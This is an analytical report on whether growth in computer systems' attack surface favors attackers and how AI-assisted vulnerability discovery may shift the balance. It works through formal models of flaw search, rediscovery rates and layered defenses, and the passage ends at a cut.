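# Does a growing attack surface favor attackers, and does AI change the answer?

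## The claim and the terms it needs

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an outsider could try to enter it, affect it or take data out of it, a definition adapted from NIST, the US standards institute. Examples include a login page, an open network port, an employee's inbox and a free code library that runs inside a company's own program. The term also covers collections of systems, such as everything a company or a country has online. The combined attack surface grows as people connect more software, devices and services every year, and a common claim in computer security is that this growth in itself favors attackers. AI complicates the claim because a program that can find weaknesses in software can help either an intruder or the software's maker.

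### The argument and its critics

The usual argument starts from the maxim, given in UT Austin's lecture slides *Why Security is Hard*, that the defender must find and remove every exploitable weakness, while "the attacker only needs to find one". By this reasoning, each added system gives the defender one more thing to cover and the attacker one more place to look.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made a statistical argument for the maxim and concluded that "attack is simply easier than defense". He imagined a product with a million bugs, a well-funded defender who finds 100,000 of them in a year, and a part-time attacker who finds one. Different testers find different bugs, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%.

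*Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the fullest recent treatment of the step about growth. The Alliance argues that security budgets usually grow more slowly than the number of systems, so each system gets less protection. Each new system is also both another target and a route intruders can use to reach older systems. The Alliance describes its model as conceptual and its numbers as illustrative, and it expects that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic about AI, which he thinks attackers can use more freely than defenders can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin also noted that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

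Critics mostly target the maxim. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security* (2018), calls it "not actually true". He argues that attackers have costs, and that defenders win when a break-in costs more than it yields. Monitoring can even reverse the maxim, because one mistake by an intruder may reveal the whole attack. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that one critical flaw may be enough to cause damage, but that most attacks take several actions, each of which could be detected. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), rejects sweeping verdicts and would judge only specific operations between specific adversaries.

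Much of this dispute is about what an attacker can do with a single flaw, which is a separate question from how growth affects attacks. Taken literally, the maxim means that one flaw is enough to break in. If every large system already contains flaws, then the attacker can already get in, and growth matters only if it makes break-ins easier or more frequent.

### Measuring an attack surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the phrase "attack surface" to software security in 2003. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, reviewed 644 works that use it and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. Some recent work uses it to mean the flaws that are open at a given moment. The distinction between points of entry and flaws matters here, so this report uses "attack surface" to mean the points of entry.

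The best-known formal measure comes from Pratyusa Manadhata, Jeannette Wing and their co-authors. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines a system's surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of entry and exit points, the pieces of the program that receive data from outside or send data out. C is the set of channels, such as network connections, over which an outsider can reach the system. I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files that the program reads and an outsider might have altered. A plain count would mislead because some of these items are far more useful to an attacker than others, so each gets a ratio of damage potential to effort. This is the harm an attacker could do through the item, divided by the work of acquiring the access rights it requires. Code that runs with full administrator privileges scores higher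 than code that runs with few, and code open to anybody scores higher than code behind a login. The measure is the triple of sums, ⟨Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d)⟩, where der is the ratio and the sums run over M, C and I.

Manadhata and Wing (2011) explain in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* that a larger total means an attacker could probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage with them. A larger total does not imply more flaws. They use the measure only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of Windows, so it gives no total for the internet. Claims about a "growing attack surface" rest on rougher counts of devices, programs and services. Nayak, Marino and colleagues point out in *Exploitation of vulnerabilities* (2014) that adding a security mechanism to an operating system may enlarge its attack surface and still make it safer.

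### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a fault in software or configuration that an attacker could use. Suppose a programmer at a company that makes file-transfer software forgets to add a check on the length of a file name. The flaw ships with the next release and goes unnoticed on every server that runs that release. Three years later, an outside researcher finds it and tells the company privately. The company writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and publishes it with a notice. The flaw also receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public record of disclosed vulnerabilities.

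The patch protects a server only once somebody installs it on that server. One customer installs it after five days and another after sixty. Those intervals are the two servers' patch lags.

To attack, a criminal needs an exploit, a working method or program that turns the flaw into access or damage. Time-to-exploit runs from public disclosure to the first observed use in an attack. If a gang found the flaw independently and used it ten days before the notice, time-to-exploit is minus ten days, and the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is public. If the gang instead learned of the flaw from the notice and needed a week to build an exploit, time-to-exploit is seven days. A customer who patched on day five is then safe, while one who waits until day sixty is exposed for another fifty-three days. On the slower customer's server, the flaw is an n-day, a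 publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but remains open wherever nobody has installed it.

The company can write its patch in private only as long as nobody else finds the flaw. The rediscovery rate is the share of vulnerabilities found by one party that another party finds independently in a given period. A higher rate helps defenders because their patches more often fix flaws that attackers have also found, but it also shortens the time a privately reported flaw stays secret. In Anderson's example the rate is low, so the defenders' finds seldom coincide with the attacker's. The security blogger Jericho (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that independent discovery is now a much greater threat to embargoes, the agreements under which several companies keep a flaw secret until all have a fix.

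A flaw can be disclosed, fixed and attacked in many different orders. *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, owners deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks occur. Six events can be arranged in 720 orders, but only 70 are possible here because, for example, nobody can deploy a fix that does not exist. The best is the order just listed. In the worst, attacks come first and the vendor learns of the flaw only after the public does. Householder and Spring (2022) published the research behind this scheme in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* Most flaws never reach every stage. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in 2020 that about 4.1% of CVE-numbered flaws had public exploit code.

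### What "favors attackers" can mean

Someone who says that growth favors attackers may mean that the total number of break-ins rises, that the risk to each system rises, or that effort spent on attacking brings a better return than effort spent on defending. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

Suppose a town has 1,000 shops that each run one web server, and intruders break into 50 of them in a year. Ten years later there are 10,000 such shops, and intruders break into 100 of them in a year. Total break-ins have doubled, but the risk per shop has fallen from 5% to 1%, so whether the town has become safer depends on which measure is used.

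Neither figure gives the return on effort, which is how many break-ins a little more work would cause or prevent. Suppose that in the later year another 100 hours of attacking would produce 20 more break-ins, while another 100 hours of upkeep across the shops would prevent two. The attackers would then get a far higher return on extra effort, even though each shop is safer than it used to be. If those two numbers were reversed, the shopkeepers would get the higher return, and there could still be 100 break-ins that year.

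The answer also depends on whether "system" means one server or a whole organization. When an organization grows from ten servers to a hundred, its risk of at least one break-in may rise even as each server gets safer.

Researchers usually call the return on effort the offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. The idea comes from the study of war. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, gives reasons to doubt that it transfers well, because offensive and defensive moves are hard to tell apart in computer networks and the balance itself is hard to measure. Still, this sense is the closest to what "attackers have the advantage" ordinarily suggests. A related term, defensive saturation, is the point at which defenders have covered so much of a finite attack surface that more effort on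 both sides helps defense. A surface that grows faster than defenders can cover it moves that point further away.

### Three kinds of growth

"More attack surface" also lumps together changes that work quite differently.

The simplest kind of growth is more copies of the same software. A million extra phones with the same operating system add no new flaw to its code, but an exploit for that code works on a million more phones, so total break-ins could well rise. The effect on return is less clear, because an attacker can spread the cost of one exploit over more victims, while the maker can spread the cost of finding and patching the flaw over more customers. The cost of installing the patch doesn't spread this way unless updates are automatic, since every copy has to be patched. The risk to the owner of one phone may not change. It might rise if the larger number of targets draws more attackers,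 or fall if the same number of attackers have more phones to choose from.

Adding distinct software is different, because new code brings new flaws. Defenders must divide their search for flaws among more products, and an attacker can pick the product they have examined least. This kind of growth could plausibly raise both the return on attacking and the total number of break-ins. It changes the risk per system only for systems that run the additional programs or connect to them. A new accounting package in one office does not change the risk to a server elsewhere that neither runs it nor connects to it.

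Connections can change that. When one system trusts another, a break-in at one can open a way into the other, so the risk to a system can rise without any new flaw in its own software. The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of systems: ten systems have 45 possible pairs and twenty have 190, though real networks use only some of them. Shared code acts as a connection too. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a compromised package used in thousands of programs, which offers a way into thousands of organizations. Of the three kinds of growth, this one seems most likely to raise the risk to each system as well as the total and the attacker's return. But the same links also carry patches and alarms, so even here the direction of the effect is uncertain.

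### What the evidence can settle

Mathematical models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, so one coherent model in which growth helps defenders is enough to refute the claim that growth must help attackers. But models cannot show which assumptions hold, and their results can change with the assumptions, as two models from 2026 illustrate. Both treat open flaws as a queue waiting for repair. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, an equal AI speed-up for both sides leaves the size of the queue unchanged. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* adds attackers who gather around a flaw for as long as it stays open, and in that model equal speed-ups do not necessarily preserve security.

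CVE counts measure the flaws that people have found and reported, so they depend on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist. They are weak evidence about break-ins. Nayak and colleagues compared Windows versions released over 11 years and found no clear trend in disclosed flaws, but fewer exploited flaws in newer versions.

Breach counts help measure total break-ins, and also risk per system when divided by the number of systems, which is often harder to find. Both measures depend on detection and reporting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) caution in the *International AI Safety Report* that an observed rise in attacks could reflect AI assistance or simply better detection. Studies of patch delay measure how long known flaws stay open on real machines, but separate data are needed to show whether anyone attacked during that time.

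Tests of AI systems under controlled conditions come closest to measuring the return on effort, because the testers know what each attempt cost. But Bengio and colleagues observe that most such tests examine isolated skills rather than a full attack, so a low cost of finding a flaw in a laboratory does not show that a full attack, such as robbing a bank, would also be cheap. Results from AI-assisted defense are also incomplete. They give the number of flaws that defenders found and repaired, but not the number that remain or the share of owners who installed the patches.

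Published reports show that attackers use AI, but not how often, because they come only from victims and AI companies that noticed an attack and chose to publish. It is seldom possible to tell whether an attack would have gone ahead without AI. The reports also rarely include attackers' costs or failed attempts, and nobody can calculate a return on effort from field evidence alone without that information.

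## Models of the search for undiscovered flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders have missed. One way to study the effect of a growing attack surface is therefore to model two parties searching the same software and count the flaws that only the attacker finds. The best-known model of this kind is in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which examines whether attacks get easier or harder when both sides invest more. The paper does not examine growth in the software itself, but its formula has a term for it.

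### The model with a fixed number of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula that turns what two rivals invest into an expected result. Here the investments are effort spent looking for flaws. A is the attacker's effort over some period and D is the defender's, where "the defender" means everybody with an interest in fixing the software, from its maker to outside researchers. N is the number of flaws in the software. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with is

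E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the fraction of all flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently, that fraction is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker finds, so the product is the expected number of zero-days. The "min" terms only keep either side from finding more flaws than exist.

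For Anderson's example of the million-bug product, the formula gives 0.9 zero-days, which matches the 90% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's one bug. Anderson drew his conclusion from that single case, while Garfinkel and Dafoe examine what happens as both sides increase their effort.

Suppose the software has ten flaws and the attacker and defender always spend the same amount. At one unit each, the attacker finds one flaw, which the defender has a 90% chance of having missed, so the expected number of zero-days is 0.9. At five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of the ten, so the expected number is 2.5. At eight units each, the attacker finds eight, but the defender has missed only two of the ten, and the expected number falls to 1.6. At ten units each, it is zero because the defender has found every flaw, even though the attacker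 has spent just as much.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. The attacker's advantage grows at first through what they call gap exploitation. The two sides find different flaws by chance, and while both have found only a few, the defender has missed nearly everything the attacker finds. The advantage later shrinks through defensive saturation, because a defender who has found most of the flaws leaves few for the attacker to find alone. The defender also fixes any flaw that both sides know about. With equal effort, the advantage peaks when each side has found half of the flaws.

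The pattern also appears in the offense-defense balance. To find one zero-day on average among the same ten flaws, an attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort if the defender uses one unit, and two units if the defender uses five. The attacker needs five units if the defender uses eight, and ten if the defender uses nine. If the defender uses more than nine, the attacker can't reach that average with any amount of effort.

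The attacker can still be very likely to hold at least one zero-day after the expected number has fallen well below its peak. If both sides find exactly eight of the ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-day only if both sides missed the same two, and the chance of that is 1 in 45. The attacker therefore has about a 98% chance of holding at least one. If each side finds nine, the chance is still 90%. This arithmetic is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, but it follows from their assumptions. It means that saturation protects a defender for whom a single zero-day would be a disaster only when it is almost complete.

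Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern has exceptions. They illustrate the pattern with a border wall. Covering the whole border is much more than twice as useful as covering half, because an attacker can walk around half a wall. Their counterexample is missile defense. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship probably cannot launch enough of them to block every approach without their getting in one another's way, so adding missiles and interceptors lets more missiles through. The pattern therefore helps defenders only if they can cover everything with a feasible amount of effort, which in software depends on N.

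### When the number of flaws grows

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the set of flaws as the attack surface, so their N is the number of flaws, not the number of points of entry. New code usually raises N, but more copies of the same code do not. The model therefore applies to growth in distinct software, including software that connects systems, but not to growth in the number of devices.

They also hold N fixed. The extension below, which lets it double, is not theirs.

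| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days with 10 flaws | Expected zero-days with 20 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If both sides keep their effort at five units while the number of flaws doubles, the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 2.5 to 3.75. They can never exceed five, however much software people write, because the attacker finds only five flaws. If both sides double their effort as the number of flaws doubles, the attacker's expected zero-days double to five, but the number per flaw stays at 0.25. If the number of flaws doubles and only the defender doubles its effort, the attacker's expected zero-days stay at 2.5.

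Growth also changes the return on effort. One more unit of attacking effort yields (N − D)/N extra zero-days, and one more unit of defending effort prevents A/N of them. With ten flaws and five units of effort a side, both figures are 0.5. With twenty flaws and the same effort, the attacker's extra unit yields 0.75 and the defender's prevents 0.25, a third as many. Doubling both efforts makes the figures equal again. In this model, growth favors attackers to the extent that the defenders' search fails to keep up with it. If the attacker's search also fails to keep up, the attacker finds no more flaws than before, but a larger share of them are zero-days.

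The risk to one system can fall even as the total number of zero-days rises. Suppose an office runs only the original software, with its ten flaws, and the other ten flaws are in a new product it doesn't use. If both sides spread their five units evenly over the two products, each product gets 2.5 units from each side. The attacker then expects 2.5 × 7.5 / 10, or about 1.9, zero-days in the office's software, down from 2.5, while the total across both products rises by half. But an attacker who wants to get into that particular office would not spread effort evenly.

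The assumption of equal spending is generous to the defender. If the attacker in the ten-flaw case spends ten units while the defender stays at one, the expected number of zero-days is nine. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the model to organizations whose security lags behind the best, and the second half of the curve helps them only if somebody invests in the search. For widely used software, that is mostly the maker, since a hospital does not search Windows for flaws, but there may be nobody to do it for a program that the hospital commissioned for its own use.

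Models with other structures can give different answers. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, models several parts of an attack mathematically and concludes that advances in finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe would expect this at low levels of effort. CSET also finds that installing patches faster might matter more than automating either exploits or patches. The ten-flaw example leaves out installation speed, because in it a flaw disappears as soon as a defender finds it.

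### Whether two searchers find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. In reality they may look in the same places, use the same tools or notice the same kinds of mistake. Garfinkel and Dafoe report in an appendix that more correlation between the two searches favors the defender, and that the basic rise and fall remains after allowing for correlation or for diminishing returns on effort. In the example with five units a side, a defender searching independently knows about half of the attacker's flaws. If correlation raises that share to 80%, the attacker is left with one zero-day instead of 2.5.

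This gave the researchers a reason to call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. Better tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, which should help attackers first and defenders later. But automated tools might also overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would help defenders from the start. The researchers suggested that data on the overlap between tools could help settle the question.

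The older evidence concerns human searchers. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker's chance of rediscovering a flaw found by a defender was "vanishingly small", in Schryen's paraphrase (*Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, 2011). If that is right, finding and fixing flaws barely reduces the number of flaws attackers hold, and publishing them may do harm. Andy Ozment studied the operating system OpenBSD, concluded that rediscoveries there were correlated, and therefore favored disclosure.

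Two larger studies came out in 2017. In one, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, analyzed a rare collection of real zero-days. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) describes the collection as 207 vulnerabilities and their exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a nation-state. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the RAND work implies others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, outsiders would find about 1.4% of them in the 90 days that makers commonly get to prepare a fix, and half in roughly twelve years.

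Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome and Android, and estimated that independent parties had found 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. The two results do not necessarily conflict. The RAND collection consists of flaws that a skilled group had kept secret, and a flaw that is easy to find is unlikely to stay in such a collection for long. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted reported flaws in products that many researchers examine and whose makers often pay for reports. The share of a typical attacker's flaws that a defender would also find may well lie between the two estimates, closer to one or the other depending on the target.

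In the model, extra searching by both sides starts to help defense once the defender has found half of the flaws. If searches are independent, the rediscovery rate estimates the share of all flaws that the other party finds in a year. Estimates of 6%, or even 20%, are well short of half, which suggests that before AI joined the search, software was at a stage where more searching by everyone helps attackers. This is a rough reading, because coverage accumulates over several years.

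In his 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same AI model to find much the same flaws, which would be good for defense. But he notes that attackers have avoided such overlap in fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program masses of malformed input until it fails. Two people who fuzz the same code in the same way get very similar results, so attackers deliberately work on code that nobody has fuzzed. An attacker who knows how the defender searches can therefore make the overlap between their findings smaller than it would be by chance.

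*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports one of the few direct measurements. In its experiment, 45 agents running the company's model Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for flaws, with a shared forum where they could divide the work and check one another's findings. The researchers compared this with the standard method, in which separate agents with no contact each examine an assigned piece of code. The cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21, with 12 in common.

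The effect of that overlap depends on which side runs which search. If a defender had run the large search and an attacker the small one, the attacker would have been left with 9 of 21 flaws. With the roles reversed, the attacker would have kept 254 of 266. Both searches used the same underlying model, but the large one used about four times as many tokens (the units of text by which AI usage is counted), and about half of its finds lay outside the core directories to which the separate agents were restricted. The small overlap therefore reflects differences in budget and scope. The overlap alone also cannot show whether the two searches are correlated. The large search could have found 12 of the small search's 21 flaws because both looked in similar places, or because it had covered more than half of all the flaws there.

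Repeated runs of the same tool find some flaws more consistently than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had several AI models each scan the same code five times. Of the 158 model findings that the security company Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the models' other reports, nearly half appeared in only one run, and 14% appeared in all five. Some of those other reports may be false alarms, so their instability is an imperfect guide to how consistently the models find real flaws. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that every tool finds the obvious flaws and luck plays a larger part in finding the rest.

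Different models also miss different flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the top rank could find flaws that an AI system had already discovered, when given the right files. Four passes by one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than a single pass did. Spreading the same number of passes over several models found still more, because the flaws they missed only partly overlapped. Models of unequal strength have less overlap in what they find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws connected with Mythos Preview, giving each model the file that contained the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a very small sample, but the test suggests that a defender with a weaker model would have missed most of the flaws that an attacker with Mythos found.

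Cases from practice suggest that independent discoveries of the same flaw are becoming more common where many people search the same popular code with similar tools. Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2026 three parties had reported the same flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, within six weeks, and that attackers tried to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Such repeated discoveries help defenders only if the fix reaches users before attackers act.

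### Whether finding flaws uses them up

The model also assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. If software behaves roughly this way, persistent searching should leave no undiscovered flaws. Researchers looked for evidence of this long before AI tools were effective, by checking whether people reported flaws in old code less often over time.

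Rescorla saw no clear depletion of flaws in mature software. Ozment and Stuart Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), found some in OpenBSD, whose developers are known for auditing their code. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated "foundational" flaws, which were present when the study began, from flaws introduced by later changes. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports of foundational flaws fell, but the fall was slow. Schryen notes that the median foundational flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. During the study period, in November 1998, Niels Provos added networking code to OpenBSD that contained a faulty comparison of two numbers, as he recounts in *The day after the zero-days* (2026). We can't tell from a falling rate of reports how many such mistakes remain undiscovered.

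The result was different for Debian, a much larger collection of open-source programs. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2020) found no clear evidence that the rate of newly identified vulnerabilities in its widely used software falls over time, even in stable releases that mainly receive fixes. One possible explanation is that OpenBSD is compact and unusually closely inspected, while Debian gathers programs from thousands of projects. In the model's terms, the same amount of attention would find a much larger share of the flaws in OpenBSD than in Debian.

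A weakness of all these studies is that they observe reports but not search effort. The rate of reports can stay level as the stock of flaws shrinks if more people are searching, and it can fall while flaws remain if researchers lose interest in a product. Schryen plotted disclosed vulnerabilities against time for 17 widely used packages, including Windows XP, Firefox and Apache, and by his classification 12 rose in a straight line. A straight line could mean that returns to effort are linear and many flaws remain, as the model assumes for low effort. Without a measure of effort, it could equally mean that people are searching harder as the stock of flaws shrinks.

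Anthropic's experiment did measure effort, in tokens. The cooperating agents found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout their run. That supports linear returns, at least up to 266 flaws in 15 projects, and gives no sign that the agents were running out of flaws to find. Lbath and colleagues consider it an open question whether flaws are being depleted, and see no sign of exhaustion in the 2026 public records for the code whose age they could determine.

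The assumption that nobody adds flaws is false over any long period, so the outcome depends on whether defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them. If defenders find five flaws a year in a product and programmers add six, the stock of undiscovered flaws grows by one each year, and the share that defenders find each year slowly shrinks toward zero. If programmers add four, the same defenders eventually clear the backlog. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defense would seem to win decisively only if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. Repairs can also fall short. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely, and Schryen notes that patches can introduce new flaws.

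Rates also matter after an attacker has found a flaw. In the model from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, the attackers who use a flaw multiply until defenders discover it and patch it. In the baseline example, attackers multiply at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' rate, and the expected total number of exploits is 34. Doubling the capability of both sides raises the attackers' net growth rate to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. A net rate is what remains after losses, so it can more than double when the underlying capability doubles. Patching is still much faster than the attackers' growth, but discovery is now slightly slower, so the expected number of exploits has no upper limit. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has no equivalent of this result, because it treats the search as a single round and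 ignores which side finds a flaw first.

### Sparse and dense search

Chauvin restates the argument with AI in mind. He describes the attacker's arsenal as the vulnerabilities the attacker has found and the defender has not, which is the quantity Garfinkel and Dafoe use. The labor to search for flaws has always been scarce, so each side has examined only a small part of existing software, a pattern he calls sparse sampling. Two sparse, independent searches seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps nearly all of the vulnerabilities it finds. Fuzzing was expected to change this but mostly did not, because it takes skilled work to set up for each program and can hardly reach some kinds of flaw.

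Chauvin thinks AI makes dense sampling possible for the first time, since the same system can examine one program after another with little preparation. If defenders find all the vulnerabilities, attackers have no zero-days left. Software makers could also search new code before they release it, so that fewer flaws reach users. In the model, that would both lower N and raise D. Chauvin expects AI zero-day discovery to favor defense in the end, but he expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough, because every patch for software already in use also alerts attackers to the flaw, and many users install patches late or never.

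The words "sparse" and "dense" can mislead because other writers apply them to the flaws rather than the search. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, from a company that runs bug bounty programs, contrasts a product with 6 flaws and one with 6,000. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement in the first product and not noticeable in the second. Likewise, under the formula, if an attacker finds five flaws, one more defensive find prevents 0.83 zero-days when there are 6 flaws and less than 0.001 when there are 6,000. So Chauvin's hope of dense searching is most plausible where flaws are sparse in HackerOne's sense, or where searching has become cheap enough for defenders to find thousands of flaws.

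The main objection is that the number of flaws to find may not be fixed. Each new generation of models might find flaws that the previous one could not detect, so N, the number of flaws a searcher can find, would rise with the searchers' ability. Suppose both sides have a model that can detect ten flaws in a program and each has found eight, leaving the attacker with an expected 1.6 zero-days. A better model then makes ten deeper flaws detectable. Before either side uses it, the defender has found only eight of twenty and is no longer near saturation. The side that gets the new model first, or uses it more, gains most. If new models keep arriving faster than defenders can work through the flaws each one reveals, defenders might never reach the second half of the curve.

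Chauvin considers both positions reasonable but mostly rejects the objection. He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods had already found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code that defenders had reviewed with them. He argues that much of what Mythos found was new because nobody had looked at that code before, not because the flaws were deep. He also thinks severe flaws tend to be easy to spot for someone reading the right piece of source code.

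The rediscovery tests give mixed evidence. In the test of six flaws connected with Mythos, the other models were given the right file and still missed most of the targets, which is evidence against the idea that severe flaws are easy to see. But the gains from repeated passes in *HoF-Bench* show that a model can find some flaws that it misses on a single attempt. A defender could find these by spending more on repeated passes, without waiting for a stronger model. Chauvin says his argument is weaker for some kinds of flaw: errors in which a program uses memory it has already released, errors that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. He is least sure how deep the last kind goes.

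## Models of many entry points and many layers of defense

Although a company can rarely count the undiscovered flaws in its software, it can count the places where an intruder might get in. That count makes it easy to put numbers on the maxim that an attacker needs only one way in, which an article in Just Security ties to the large attack surfaces of modern networks. It is also easy to put numbers on the main reply, that an intruder who gets in usually still has other defenses to beat.

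### The chance that at least one entry point fails

Suppose an organization has m entry points, and in a given year each lets an intruder in with probability q, independently of the others. All of them hold with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If q is 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% with 100 entry points and 63% with 1,000. To keep it at 9.5% with 1,000 entry points, the organization must cut q to 0.01%. While the total risk is small, q has to fall about in proportion to the rise in m to keep the risk constant.

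This is the strongest simple argument that growth favors attackers, but it concerns the risk to a whole organization. Each entry point is as safe as before, and a thousand companies with one server each would expect as many break-ins in total as one company with a thousand servers.

The formula also underestimates the risk when entry points vary in security and q is their average. If 999 points are perfectly secure and one is wide open, the average q is still 0.1%, but a break-in is certain. Securing one forgotten server can therefore reduce the risk more than a small improvement everywhere else.

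### Layers behind each entry point

Security engineers answer the argument that an intruder needs only one way in with defense in depth, which means placing several defenses between an intruder and anything valuable. An intruder might have to get past a firewall, a login, antivirus software and a monitoring system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers without working out how much a layer helps.

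Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, offers such a calculation. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, starts from the fact that worms and botnets already attack at enormous scale but repeat the same technique, so a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. He asks what would happen if AI made every attempt different. In his "blockade" model, an attacker must defeat n layers in one attempt, each layer fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is

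L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With five attempts and ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. Each added layer multiplies the risk by 0.43, so three more layers multiply it by 0.08, which offsets a tenfold rise in attempts. The defender would need 27 layers to keep the risk at 0.1% against five million attempts, or ten layers that each fail only 11% of the time.

Lohn doesn't apply the model to a growing attack surface, but it extends easily. One attempt at each of m entry points is the same as m attempts, and q in the weakest-link formula becomes p^n. With eight of these layers behind each entry point, q is about 0.12%. The chance of a breach is then 11% with 100 entry points and 69% with 1,000. Adding three layers behind each of the 1,000 points lowers the chance to 9%.

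Under these assumptions, an organization can grow tenfold without becoming easier to breach if it adds layers of defense, even if no single layer gets stronger. But the new layers must protect every entry point, including forgotten ones. A monitoring system that covers the whole network does this cheaply, though if it fails, every entry point loses that layer at once.

Lohn assumes that all layers are equally strong and calls this cautious, because uneven layers stop more attacks for the same average failure rate. If one of two layers always holds and the other always fails, the average failure rate is 50% and no attack gets through. Unevenness among entry points has the opposite effect, as the example of the single open server showed.

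### Layers that buy time

A layer can also be useful even if it only slows the intruder until somebody notices. In Lohn's "delay" model, every layer eventually gives way. Defenders detect an intruder at rate λ, and the intruder takes time τ to get past each layer. The chance of passing n layers undetected is e^(−λτn).

The product λτ measures how fast defenders are relative to attackers. If it equals 1, detection takes as long on average as getting past one layer, and an intruder has a 37% chance of passing one layer unseen and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing ten. If AI doubles the speed of both sides, λ doubles and τ halves, so their product and each attempt's chance of success stay the same. Attackers can make more attempts per year, but relatively few extra layers offset that. With λτ at 1, the defender needs 21 layers to keep the overall risk of a breach below 0.1% against a million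 attempts, and 35 against a trillion.

The result is much worse for the defender if only the attackers get faster. If they double their speed, λτ falls to 0.5, and the chance of passing ten layers unseen rises from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 148. Each attempt is then about 150 times as likely to pass unseen, whereas doubling the number of attempts at most doubles the overall risk. The defender would need twenty layers to bring the chance back to 1 in 22,000.

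Lohn finds it hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Network scans are already automatic, a phishing email has to wait for a person to open it, and stolen files move no faster than the network allows. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve large file transfers or by locking accounts after several wrong passwords. *Deception and Detection*, published in *International Security*, argues more confidently that defenders have more to gain from AI automation because attacks depend on creative deception. If that is right, AI would raise λτ.

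### Attackers who learn

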